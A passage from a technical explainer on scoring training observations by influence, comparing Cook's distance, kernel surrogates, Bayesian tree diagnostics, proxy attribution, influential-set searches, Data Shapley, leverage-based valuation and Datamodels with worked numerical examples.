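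In the kernel ridge model, deleting the same observation lowers the prediction from 4 to 2.5, the mean of the other four outcomes. Its effect is +1.5, compared with −4.6 in the straight-line model, although its weight is large and positive in both. This calculation keeps the kernel and λ fixed. Analysts usually choose them by testing on parts of the training data, so in practice deleting an observation can also change the measure of similarity.

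Deleting a training observation can move a forest's splits. The next table compares the weights in the two-tree forest at x = 10 with two versions of deletion, one that keeps the original leaves and one that finds the best splits again.

| Deleted observation | Weight | Effect with the same leaves | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x = 3 | 0.17 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
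| x = 4 | 0.42 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| x = 10 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first two observations have zero weight, yet deleting either one changes the prediction because the best split moves. The last two have equal weights but opposite effects.

Geertsema and Lu state that an AXIL weight is not a leave-one-out effect, and they ran a test of each on 20 regression datasets. In the first test, they changed training outcomes while keeping the trees fixed. AXIL predicted the resulting changes perfectly, as it must by construction. The average correlation was 0.67 for TREX, which takes its scores from a kernel surrogate, and 0.28 for BoostIn, which sums gradient products over the sequence of trees.

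In the second test they removed between 0.1% and 2% of the training observations, starting with those that had the largest scores for a given prediction, and retrained the model. Removing the observations AXIL chose changed the prediction most on 14 datasets, and on four others the difference from the best method was not statistically significant. On the Titanic dataset the average change was 14.0 for AXIL, 9.8 for TREX and 1.3 for random removal. So the weights help find observations that matter in retraining. But AXIL was significantly better than every other method on only five datasets, and BoostIn was the best or statistically tied with the best on 11, despite its weak correlation in the first test. Measuring sensitivity to outcomes accurately evidently matters less once the trees can change. The removal test also ranks observations and deletes them in groups, so it does not check whether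 any single weight matches the effect of deleting that observation.

The 99% match that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report for neural networks applies to the forecasts of one trained network. Retraining without a quarter could produce different hidden features, and therefore different similarities between the present and the past.

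## Can observations be scored when the model can only be queried?

Customers and outside auditors can often query a model but have no access to its parameters or training procedure. Queries may be enough to reconstruct the model, but they cannot show what deleting an observation would do. Suppose the outcomes in the five-point example had been 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 5.4. These lie exactly on the line y = 1.4 + 0.4x, so least squares would return the same line as before, and deleting any one of them would change nothing. With the actual outcomes, deleting the observation at x = 10 moves the prediction there from 5.4 to 10. The two models give the same prediction for every input, so no method that relies on queries alone can distinguish them.

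### Rebuilding a model from a few observations

Ghidini and colleagues define observation-specific explanations as non-negative numbers, one per observation, proportional to each observation's importance for the model. The definition leaves "importance" open, and Cook's distance would satisfy it too. The scores get their meaning from the surrogate, which is a weighted sum of kernels:

f*(x) = Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

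Here k is a kernel, as in kernel ridge regression. With the same Gaussian kernel as before, exp(−d²/2), each selected observation adds a smooth bump centred on its input, and the coefficient cᵢ sets the bump's height. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit selects the observations one at a time:

1. Query the black box at every observation's input, and start with a surrogate that predicts zero everywhere.
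2. Select the observation where the surrogate's error is largest.
3. Add a bump there and recalculate all the coefficients, so that the surrogate matches the black box exactly at every selected observation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error falls below a chosen tolerance.

Step 2 follows the version in *Fast Empirical Scenarios* (Multerer, Schneider and Sen, 2023), which Ghidini and colleagues cite. Ghidini and colleagues themselves describe choosing the observation that leaves the smallest maximum error, which would require trying every candidate. The cited algorithm selects m of n observations in time proportional to m²n.

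For the fitted line in the example, the algorithm selects x = 10 first because its prediction, 5.4, is furthest from zero. It then selects x = 4, 2 and 1, which leaves an error of only 0.03 at x = 3. The algorithm would stop there with a tolerance of 1% relative to the overall size of the predictions, but would also select x = 3 if the tolerance were much tighter.

An observation's score is the absolute value of its coefficient divided by the largest absolute coefficient. An observation that the algorithm does not select scores 0, perhaps only because it resembles a selected one. If the data contained two copies of the observation at x = 10, one would score 1 and the other 0, whereas in the regression each copy would have a leverage of 0.48.

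Ghidini and colleagues also bound the surrogate's error at every observation by the tolerance times the norm of the black-box function, which measures the function's size and roughness as defined by the kernel. This bound adds little at the observations, because the analyst has already queried the black box there and can calculate the errors directly. A guarantee at other inputs requires the black box to belong to the kernel's family of functions. The standard kernels produce continuous functions, so the guarantee does not cover tree ensembles, whose predictions jump at each split.

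Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk (2021) compare several selection rules, including the one in step 2, in *Analysis of target data-dependent greedy kernel algorithms*. One alternative uses the power function, which gives the largest possible error at an input for functions of a given norm. Like leverage, it depends only on the inputs and is large far from the selected ones. Another rule multiplies the error by the power function, much as Cook's distance combines residual and leverage. Wenzel and colleagues prove that rules that use the error converge faster than rules based on inputs alone, up to a logarithmic factor. Using the error helps reconstruction, but it also makes the selection depend on the shape of the fitted function, regardless of what produced that shape.

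### Three tests

Ghidini and colleagues tried the method on two mathematical formulas and one trained model.

| Black box | Observations | Kernel | Selected | Where the high scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function | 1,000 | Gaussian | 36 | Points that outline the data |
| Ackley function | 1,000 | Matérn | 370 | Sparse areas |
| AdaBoost model of possum length | 101 | Exponential | 20 | Sparse areas and the edges of the data |

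The Ackley function is a standard test for optimisation methods because it has many local peaks and troughs. Most of the selected points lay near these, so the algorithm found informative places to sample. For both the Ackley function and the quadratic, the tolerance was 0.001 and the reconstruction errors were around 0.0001. The Ackley function needed ten times as many points, but the kernel also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the function's complexity.

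AdaBoost combines many weak models, usually small decision trees. Here it predicted a possum's length from other body measurements, with a mean squared error of 3.64 on lengths averaging about 87 cm. Of the two highest-scoring possums, number 24 had a narrow skull (54.9), long feet (75) and large ears (53.5), while number 48 had a wider skull (59.6), short feet (64) and small ears (43.9).

None of the tests deletes an observation and retrains a model. For the AdaBoost model, 101 refits would have taken little time, but the paper does not report any. The tests therefore support the claim that a few observations can reproduce the predictions, but they do not show whether the high-scoring possums influenced the model.

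### The coefficient as a leave-one-out error

The scores do have an exact link to case deletion, but the deletion takes place in the surrogate. Let K be the matrix of similarities between the selected observations and f the column of the black box's predictions for them, so that Kc = f. Now remove observation i from the surrogate, keep the other selected observations, and write c₍₋ᵢ₎ for the new coefficients, with a zero in position i. The new surrogate still matches the black box at the others, so K(c − c₍₋ᵢ₎) is zero except in position i. There it equals rᵢ, the black box's prediction minus the new surrogate's. Multiplying by K⁻¹ and reading off entry i gives

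cᵢ = rᵢ × (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Each coefficient is the surrogate's leave-one-out error at that point times the matching diagonal entry of the inverse kernel matrix. Numerical analysts usually use this identity in reverse, dividing each coefficient by its diagonal entry to get all the leave-one-out errors from a single fit. *Numerical cubature on scattered data by adaptive interpolation* (2023), for example, does this to help choose the kernel's width. *B-spline-Based ALE-MFS Framework for Evolving Domains* (2026) credits the formula to Rippa and traces leave-one-out checks to Allen's prediction sum of squares, a criterion from regression.

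The table applies the identity to the five-point line, with a Gaussian kernel and all five observations selected.

| x | Black box's prediction | Leave-one-out error | Diagonal entry | Coefficient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 1.93 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 3.43 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 3.43 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.44 | 1.93 | 2.78 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.40 | 1.00 | 5.40 | 1.00 |

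The observation at x = 10 has no close neighbours, so without it the surrogate predicts zero there and the error equals the black box's entire prediction. This suggests why high scores are concentrated in sparse areas and at the edges of the data. A surrogate whose bumps fade with distance tends to predict poorly there once an observation is removed, whatever the black box learned from that observation.

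Cook's distance also multiplies an error by a factor that depends on the inputs. It equals the squared leave-one-out residual times the leverage, divided by ps². But leverage is highest for an isolated input, where the diagonal entry is lowest. The diagonal entry is 1.00 at x = 10, compared with 3.43 at x = 2 and x = 3, which have neighbours on both sides.

In kernel ridge regression, the difference comes from what the residual is divided by. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) proves that the leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the point's leverage, just as in least squares. The coefficient is the ordinary residual divided by the penalty λ, as in the representer sum. As λ shrinks to zero, the model approaches an exact fit to its data, so every residual goes to 0 and every leverage goes to 1, but both ratios still have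 limits. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) uses the limit of the residual over 1 − hᵢ to obtain a leave-one-out formula for models that fit their data exactly. The limit of the residual over λ is the surrogate's coefficient.

The score therefore corresponds to a raw residual, with no correction for leverage. Using rᵢ² alone would be closer to Cook's distance, because removing observation i changes the surrogate's value at only one of the selected inputs. In the example, rᵢ² would rank x = 1 above x = 2, while the published score ranks x = 2 first.

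*Improvement of code behaviour in a design of experiments by metamodeling* (2015) gives the same identity for kriging, a form of kernel interpolation that comes with error estimates. There, the reciprocal of the diagonal entry, 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, is the variance of the leave-one-out prediction, so the coefficient is the leave-one-out error divided by its variance. A moderate error among close neighbours, where the surrogate should have been accurate, can therefore produce as large a coefficient as a big error in an otherwise empty region.

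### How much the kernel matters

Ghidini and colleagues call the choice of kernel "of paramount importance" and leave studying its effect to future work. The next table shows three sets of scores for the five-point line. The exponential kernel is exp(−d). The last column uses the Gaussian kernel after subtracting the mean, 3, from every prediction.

| x | Gaussian | Exponential | Gaussian, mean subtracted |
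|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the kernel moves x = 3 from last place to third. Subtracting a constant from the predictions has an even larger effect, because the surrogate has no intercept and its bumps must account for the average prediction as well as the differences. The score for x = 4 drops from 0.52 to 0.15, although the shape of the line is the same. For a model that predicts temperature, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit could reorder the observations.

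The accuracy of a kernel fit also depends strongly on the kernel's width, as *Bayesian Approach for Radial Kernel Parameter Tuning* (2023) notes. If the kernel is so narrow that the bumps do not overlap, K becomes the identity matrix and each coefficient equals the prediction itself, so the scores only show which predictions are largest. In the possum test, cross-validation chose a length scale of 0.000932 for standardised measurements. Under the usual definition of the exponential kernel, exp(−d/length scale), even two very similar possums would then have almost no similarity, and 20 of them could not reproduce the predictions for the other 81. The test presumably used a different definition of the length scale, which anyone repeating it would need to know.

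The method appeared in the xAI 2024 conference proceedings, and no later work seems to build on it, dispute it or check its scores against retraining.

### Cook's distance by refitting

An analyst who has the training data and can run the training procedure does not need a surrogate. The R package *auditor* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) calculates Cook's distance for any model that returns a number. It uses the hat matrix for linear and generalised linear models. For other models, it deletes each observation in turn, refits the model and adds up the squared changes in the predictions.

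The paper divides this sum by ns² in its general definition but by ps² in its formula for linear models. In the five-point example the sum is 23, which gives 6.9 with the first denominator and 17.25 with the second. Both denominators give the same ranking within one model, but distances from a linear model and a random forest are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Refitting a random forest also draws new random samples, so part of each distance may come from chance.

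Gosiewska and Biecek show that two observations can change how models compare, even in a dataset of 2,000. They simulated 1,998 observations, added two outliers by hand and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector machine. The random forest had the lowest mean squared error and the support vector machine the lowest mean absolute error. After they removed the outliers and refitted all three models, the support vector machine was clearly the best. But they found the outliers from residual plots, so the demonstration does not test Cook's distance.

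### Diagnostics for Bayesian trees

Some models make refitting unnecessary because fitting them once produces many alternative fits. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) predict with a sum of small trees, typically 200. The fitting algorithm produces thousands of such sums, called posterior draws, all plausible given the data. *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models* (Pratola, George and McCulloch, 2023) builds three diagnostics from these draws.

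One is Cook's distance for a tree with B leaves:

Dᵢ = (1/B) × (eᵢ/σ)² × nᵢ/(nᵢ − 1)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and nᵢ is the number of observations in observation i's leaf, including i. The expression is Cook's formula with a leverage of 1/nᵢ. In the single-split tree that puts x = 3, 4 and 10 in one leaf, the observation at x = 10 has a Cook's distance of 0.45 with s² in place of σ², compared with 17.25 for the straight line. Its distant input gives it no extra leverage, since a leaf weights all its observations equally. The formula holds the splits fixed, but averaging over the draws covers many different sets of splits.

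The conditional predictive ordinate (CPO) is the probability density that the model would give to an observation's outcome if it were fitted only to the other observations. Pratola and colleagues estimate its inverse without refitting, by averaging 1/density over the existing draws, where the density is the one each draw gives to that outcome. This average is dominated by draws that fit the observation badly, which would become more plausible if the observation were removed. The last diagnostic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, estimates how far the removal would shift the entire distribution of draws.

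Pratola and colleagues tested the diagnostics on a cubic curve with 100 observations and on the Branin function, a curved surface, with 500. When the data contained no influential observations, the mean Cook's distance and the finite CPO values raised no false alarms. The divergence always flags something, because its cut-off is a percentile of its own values. They then planted one influential observation at the centre of the input space and one at its edge. On the cubic curve, all the diagnostics flagged both. On the Branin function, Cook's distance easily identified the edge observation, but several ordinary observations scored about as high as the central one.

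The CPO and divergence formulas return infinity when removing an observation would leave a leaf with fewer than five observations. This happened to eight observations in the Branin data before any planting, mostly near the edges or where the function changes rapidly. An infinite value may therefore show only that the model had little data in that region.

### Proxies for a closed model

When the training procedure is secret but the training data are available, an analyst can train a proxy model and use it to score the observations. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this with TRAK, a method that scores training observations using compressed gradients. They retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of its data and measured the rank correlation between each subset's summed scores and the retrained model's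 outputs, where 1 is perfect. Their image test used 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with ResNet-9 as the target model.

| Proxy | Parameters relative to target | Trained on the data only | Also trained to imitate the target's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same design | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9, smaller | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
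| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column shows that queries add very little. Imitation brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's, but Zhang and colleagues point out that models with similar outputs can still have different gradients. The two versions of the five-point line are an extreme case, with identical predictions but different residuals and therefore different gradients.

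Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it comes from the same architecture family as the target. Their results for music and text fit this. A three-layer music model scored 0.45 as a proxy for a six-layer one, compared with 0.46 for a proxy with the target's exact design. On images, however, ResNet-18 was a worse proxy than the plain convolutional network, even though it shares the target's name and general design. An analyst who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could easily choose a poor proxy and, without access to the target, would have no way to find out.

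For the language model GPT-2, scores from the publicly available version reached 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 from a version fine-tuned on the data. Useful scores evidently don't require a model that has learned from the observations. They may partly reflect similarities between texts that GPT-2 could already represent before fine-tuning, which would also explain why proxies can work.

The four approaches need very different access.

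| Approach | Data needed | Access to the model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel surrogate | Inputs only, from any source | Queries | One surrogate |
| Cook's distance by refitting | Training inputs and outcomes | Training procedure | One refit per observation |
| Bayesian tree diagnostics | Training inputs and outcomes | Posterior draws | No refits |
| Attribution through a proxy | Training inputs and outcomes | Architecture; queries optional | At least one proxy |

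Only the kernel surrogate works without the training data, which may be harder to obtain than the model's architecture. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the data, partly because transparency rules are expanding. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary does not list individual observations, so an outsider would still have none to score.

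## What happens when observations act together?

Suppose the last observation of the five-point example appears in the data twice. The fitted line becomes y = 1.46 + 0.375x, which predicts 5.21 at x = 10. Deleting either copy raises the prediction to 5.40, a change of 0.19, but deleting both raises it to 10, a change of 4.79. No other single deletion moves the prediction by more than 0.19, so an analyst who deletes one observation at a time would conclude that no observation matters much to this prediction.

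### Masking and swamping

Statisticians call it masking when single deletions fail to reveal observations that are influential only as a group. Duplicating the observation at x = 10 lowers the Cook's distance from 17.25 to 0.07 for each copy, because when one copy is deleted, the other keeps the fitted line almost where it was.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which ordinary observations look influential because a group elsewhere has displaced the fit. With both copies present, the observation at x = 1 has the largest Cook's distance, 0.61, and the observation at x = 4 has the largest studentised residual, 1.59, although both lie exactly on y = x. Without the two copies, deleting either of these observations does not change the fit.

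The deletion identity for a set of observations S shows why single scores don't add up. Let X_S and e_S hold the rows and residuals of the set, and let H_S be the block of the hat matrix that belongs to it. Then

b − b₍₋S₎ = (X′X)⁻¹X_S′(I − H_S)⁻¹e_S

For one observation, the bracket is 1 − h. Each copy has a leverage of 0.479 and a residual of −0.208, so deleting one copy divides the other's residual by 0.521. Because the copies share an input, every entry of H_S is 0.479, and deleting both divides each residual by 1 − 0.958 = 0.042. Adding the exact effects of deleting each copy alone gives −0.38, but the effect of deleting both is 12.5 times as large. Adding ordinary influence-function estimates gives −0.20. Rescaled influence functions correct each observation for its own leverage but still add the results, so they also give −0.38.

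Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derive a simpler form of the same identity:

b − b₍₋S₎ = (X₋S′X₋S)⁻¹X_S′e_S

Here X₋S holds the rows that remain. The residual terms do add up, but the inverse matrix depends on the whole set.

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the joint effect of related observations is usually larger than the sum of their separate effects. Effects can also cancel. In a dataset on crime in American communities, Konrad and Kuschnig found two pairs of observations that pull one coefficient in opposite directions, so deleting all four changes the coefficient little.

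Ignoring interactions can also lead to a poor choice of training data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes retraining a small network on the 500 to 5,000 handwritten-digit images with the best influence scores. It reports worse results than with randomly picked images, because the selected sets left out entire classes.

### Deleting sets of observations

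Cook's distance extends directly to sets by replacing b₍₋ᵢ₎ with b₍₋S₎. It is 46 for the two copies together. The difficulty is knowing which set to try. At a microsecond per set, checking every set of 10 among 100 observations would take about 200 days, and checking every set of 11 would take four and a half years.

Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested a shortcut in 1980, which was to delete the most influential observation, refit, and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) traces today's greedy searches to this procedure. Its success depends on the measure of influence. If the analyst ranks observations by their effect on the prediction at x = 10, the first step deletes one copy, and the other then has an effect of −4.6. If the analyst ranks by Cook's distance, swamping causes the search to delete x = 1 and then x = 2, leaving both copies in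 place.

### Can dropping a few observations reverse a conclusion?

Economists often care about a single number, such as the effect of a policy, and whether a handful of people determine its sign. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how far that number, φ, can move if the analyst drops at most a share α of the data. They give each observation a weight ωᵢ, equal to 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes, and approximate the result with a straight line:

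φ(ω) ≈ φ + Σ(ωᵢ − 1)ψᵢ

The score ψᵢ is the derivative of φ with respect to observation i's weight, which is its influence function up to scale. The search has three steps:

1. Fit the model once and compute every ψᵢ.
2. Sort the scores and drop the observations that push φ furthest in the unwanted direction, up to the permitted share.
3. Refit without them.

Refitting the model without the selected observations gives the actual change from deleting them rather than an estimate, so the worst possible change must be at least that large. For the prediction at x = 10 with two deletions allowed, the search picks the two copies but estimates a rise of only 0.20, while refitting gives a rise of 4.79.

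Broderick and colleagues also explain why a precise estimate can be fragile. The standard error of an estimate is a noise term divided by √n, so it shrinks as data accumulate. Dropping a fixed share of the data changes the estimate by roughly the same noise term times a constant, however large n is. If the scores follow a normal distribution and α is 1%, the constant is 0.0266. The usual margin for statistical significance, 1.96/√n, falls below 0.0266 at about 5,400 observations. In larger samples, an estimate can be significant even though dropping 1% of the data would reverse its sign, and this can happen when the model is correct and there are no outliers.

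The first application is to Oregon's lottery for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Winning raised the share of people who said their health was not poor by 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Dropping 156 people, or 0.67% of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative, and dropping 224 made it negative and statistically significant.

The second is Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. In the last period studied, its estimated effect on poor households' consumption changed sign only after 697 of them (6.6%) were dropped. For their ineligible neighbours, dropping 30 households (0.7%) reversed the sign, and dropping three made the effect statistically insignificant. The original study had already removed neighbours with very high consumption, so trimming outliers had not made the result robust.

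The most extreme case comes from seven trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. In the Mexican trial, with about 16,500 households, dropping one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from −4.5 to 0.4, and dropping 15 made it significantly positive. But none of the seven original estimates was significantly different from zero, so their signs were never well established. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying fragile results to other populations, rather than discarding them.

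### When the search fails

Huang and colleagues looked for cases in which deleting a small set of observations reverses the sign of a regression coefficient, but a search misses that set even after refitting. The table compares three searches: adding influence scores, adding exact single-deletion effects, and exact greedy deletion with a refit after each step.

| Data | Observations | Set that reverses the sign | Coefficient before and after | Influence scores | Exact single effects | Greedy |
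|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier (simulated) | 1,001 | 1 | 1 → −1 | Misses | Finds | Finds |
| Small cluster far away (simulated) | 1,010 | 10 | 0.52 → −0.99 | Misses | Misses | Finds |
| Inputs nearly constant apart from a cluster (simulated) | 1,010 | 10 | 7.40 → −1.04 | Misses | Misses | Finds |
| Activity of two genes in mouse cells | 65,539 | 172 | 0.54 → −0.003 | Misses | Misses | Finds |
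| House prices and pool area | 340 | 3 | 208 → −7 | Misses | Misses | Finds |
| Sparrow measurements | about 130 | 1 | −0.69 → 0.40 | Finds | Finds | Finds |

The error in the first row comes from the missing leverage factor, not from masking. The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its influence score is nearly zero, so the search drops an ordinary observation instead. Exact single-deletion effects fix this but fail once the outliers form a cluster. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a line through the origin, the sum of two neighbouring observations' single-deletion effects tends to zero as the two move away together, whatever their joint effect is.

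With 75,000 observations and 50 inputs, adding up influence scores took 0.03 seconds, greedy deletion took 76 seconds, and a method based on mathematical optimisation took about an hour. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend greedy deletion. They also recommend plots, since a scatter plot would have shown many of these clusters immediately.

Greedy deletion can go wrong too, because it never puts an observation back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. They replace the greedy search with one that is exact for a single coefficient, under a condition explained below. Let x̃ᵢ be observation i's input minus what the other columns predict for it, which for a straight line is just the mean. The effect of deleting S on the coefficient is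 then a ratio. Its numerator is the sum of x̃ᵢeᵢ over the deleted observations, and its denominator is the sum of x̃ᵢ² over those that remain. To find the set of size k with the largest ratio:

1. Set η to zero.
2. Score every observation by x̃ᵢeᵢ + ηx̃ᵢ² and select the k highest.
3. Set η to the ratio for the selected set, and return to step 2 until the set stops changing.

The second term gives higher scores to observations whose removal leaves little curvature. Suppose an analyst wants the two deletions that raise the slope most in the six-point data, which means reversing the sign of x̃ᵢeᵢ. In the first round, the observation at x = 4 ties with the two copies. If the algorithm happens to select x = 4 and one copy, the curvature term ranks both copies above x = 4 in the next round. With a million observations and sets of 100,000, the search took less than a fifth of a second.

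The condition is that x̃ᵢ stays fixed after the deletion. In the six-point data, removing both copies lowers the mean input from 5 to 2.5. The algorithm finds the right pair but calculates a slope increase of 0.07, whereas a refit with a new intercept gives 0.625. This matters less when deleting a few households from a trial of thousands, because the means hardly change.

In the microcredit trials, greedy deletion usually changed the estimate by close to the largest possible amount, though the households it removed often differed from the optimal set. In Mongolia, however, one early choice left the greedy search well short of the largest possible decrease in the estimate. These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who asked only whether a search finds some small set that reverses the conclusion.

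A search over billions of sets will always find one with a large effect, so the size of the effect alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) test whether a set's effect is excessive. They divide the rest of the data into blocks, find the most influential set in each, and use these maxima to estimate how large the maximum should be by chance. In a dataset on law students, 77 of 20,800 observations reversed the sign of a coefficient, which the test classified as ordinary variation. In the Boston housing data, six of 506 observations accounted for two thirds of the estimated effect of crime on house prices, which the test found excessive (p = 0.001). They recommend investigating such a set before deciding whether to exclude it.

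### Data Shapley values

A search identifies one set but does not divide its effect among the members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, do this with the rule that SHAP applies to features. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set S. The data Shapley value of observation i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S of the other observations, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with |S| members. Like SHAP, this averages over all orders, in this case those in which observations could join the training set. A leave-one-out score uses only the change when the observation joins last.

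The two copies illustrate the difference when the first four observations always stay in the training set and V is the prediction at x = 10 instead of a measure of performance. Adding the first copy moves the prediction from 10 to 5.4, and adding the second moves it to 5.21. Each copy is equally likely to be added first, so each has a value of (−4.60 − 0.19)/2 = −2.40. The two values add up to the joint effect of −4.79, so the copies no longer mask each other. But −2.40 does not predict the effect of deleting one copy, which still changes the prediction by only 0.19.

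Four conditions, or axioms, single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the values add up to V for all the data minus V for no data.
- Symmetry: two observations that contribute equally to every set have equal values.
- Dummy: an observation that never changes V has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if V is a sum of two measures, the values for each measure add up too.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. Its main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means about 10¹⁵ models for 50 observations. In practice, analysts sample random orderings of the observations and average the results.

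### Fewer models, or fewer interactions

Some models use only a few training observations for each prediction, such as the target point's nearest neighbours or the observations in its leaf of a tree. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the Shapley calculation to these observations, called the support set. A support set of 10 observations has 1,024 subsets, however large the dataset. Support sets for different target points overlap, so the algorithm trains a model on each distinct subset once and reuses the result. Yang and colleagues prove that no correct algorithm can train fewer models.

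Restricting the calculation to the support set introduces no error if observations outside it never matter. Otherwise, the error in an observation's value is at most half the total amount by which outside observations can change its contribution. The factor is one half because each outside observation comes before the one being valued in only half of all random orders.

The restriction can mislead for tree-based models. Yang and colleagues take the support set from one model trained on all the data and assign a score of zero to every observation outside it. But deleting such an observation can still move a split and change the prediction, as in the earlier two-tree forest.

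Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what the value becomes when many owners pool their data. With I owners, the value of owner i's dataset approaches

nᵢcᵢ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / (n̄I)

Here nᵢ is the size of the dataset and n̄ is the average size. The factor cᵢ measures how much the dataset differs from the general pool in the direction that improves performance. For large I, the expression shrinks like log I / I. If each owner has one observation, this is the ordinary data Shapley value.

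Because cᵢ is a first-order quantity, much like an influence function, the leading term leaves out interactions between particular owners, which are the reason for using Shapley values. These interactions may still matter in practice, since the error shrinks like 1/I, only slightly faster than the leading term. Even with 1,000 owners, the sum in the formula is only about 7.5. The proof also assumes that performance depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data and not on its amount, so a larger sample from the same distribution has no benefit in itself.

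### Can leverage replace the Shapley value?

In *Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores*, Mendoza-Smith (2025) proposes scoring each observation by its share of the total leverage, which requires no retraining. In the original five-point example, the shares are 0.19, 0.14, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.46. Mendoza-Smith defines V as the span of the selected rows (the directions they cover) and states that the scores then satisfy the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms, but not linearity.

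The dummy axiom applies only to rows of zeros here. An observation is a dummy only if it adds nothing to any set, including the empty set, and any nonzero row adds a direction to the empty set. A model with an intercept has no rows of zeros, so it has no dummies. Mendoza-Smith argues in the proof that a row covered by the others has zero leverage. This is false, because the other four rows cover the row at x = 4, which has leverage 0.20.

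Symmetry also fails if V counts the dimensions covered. In the example, any one row covers one dimension and any two rows cover both, so all five observations contribute equally to every set. Their Shapley values must therefore be equal, but their leverage shares range from 0.10 to 0.46.

Counting dimensions also has a practical drawback, which Mendoza-Smith acknowledges: once the rows cover every dimension, further data appear worthless. Ridge leverage avoids this by adding a penalty λ:

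hᵢ(λ) = xᵢ′(X′X + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

Every nonzero row now has some value, however much data there is. The paper accepts that this violates the dummy axiom, but argues that even redundant observations make estimates more precise.

Neither version uses the outcomes, so a buyer who priced data by leverage would pay as much for wrong labels as for right ones. The paper's guarantee for models trained on a leverage-based sample avoids this problem by assuming that the outcomes follow a linear model without error.

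The experiment tests leverage as a way to choose which images to label. A small network started with 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and received five more in each of 40 rounds. Selecting images by ridge leverage, calculated from the network's last hidden layer, gave an average accuracy of 84.6% over five runs, the highest of six selection methods. Leverage has an advantage in this task because it can be calculated without the labels, which are not yet known. But the experiment does not compare leverage with data Shapley values, so it provides no evidence that one can replace the other.

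### Datamodels

Instead of averaging contributions according to a set of axioms, an analyst can learn from examples how the training set determines a prediction. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the data and record each one's output for a target point. They then regress the outputs on which observations each subset included:

output after training on S ≈ Σ θᵢ, summed over the observations i in S

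The coefficient θᵢ is observation i's score. Training the models takes most of the computation, but each model provides information about every observation. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a simpler related method called downsampling, which compares the average loss of models trained with and without an observation. Its inventors used 4,000 models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, where leave-one-out scores would need 50,001.

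Ilyas and colleagues tested their regressions on CIFAR-10 subsets not used for fitting. They trained 100 models on each subset and averaged the outputs to remove the randomness of training. The predicted and actual averages matched almost perfectly, even for individual target images. A sum of separate scores can therefore predict a deep network's average output well, at least for random subsets.

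A linear regression on which observations are included cannot capture how the two copies act together. With the first four observations always included, the prediction at x = 10 is 10 with neither copy, 5.40 with one and 5.21 with both. A regression with an intercept gives each copy a coefficient of −2.40, the same as its Shapley value, and is off by 1.10 in every case. Random subsets also provide little evidence about larger groups. If each subset contains half the data, only about one in a thousand omits all ten members of a cluster, so a regression can predict well on such subsets and still give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing the cluster.

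## How do observation scores and feature scores differ?

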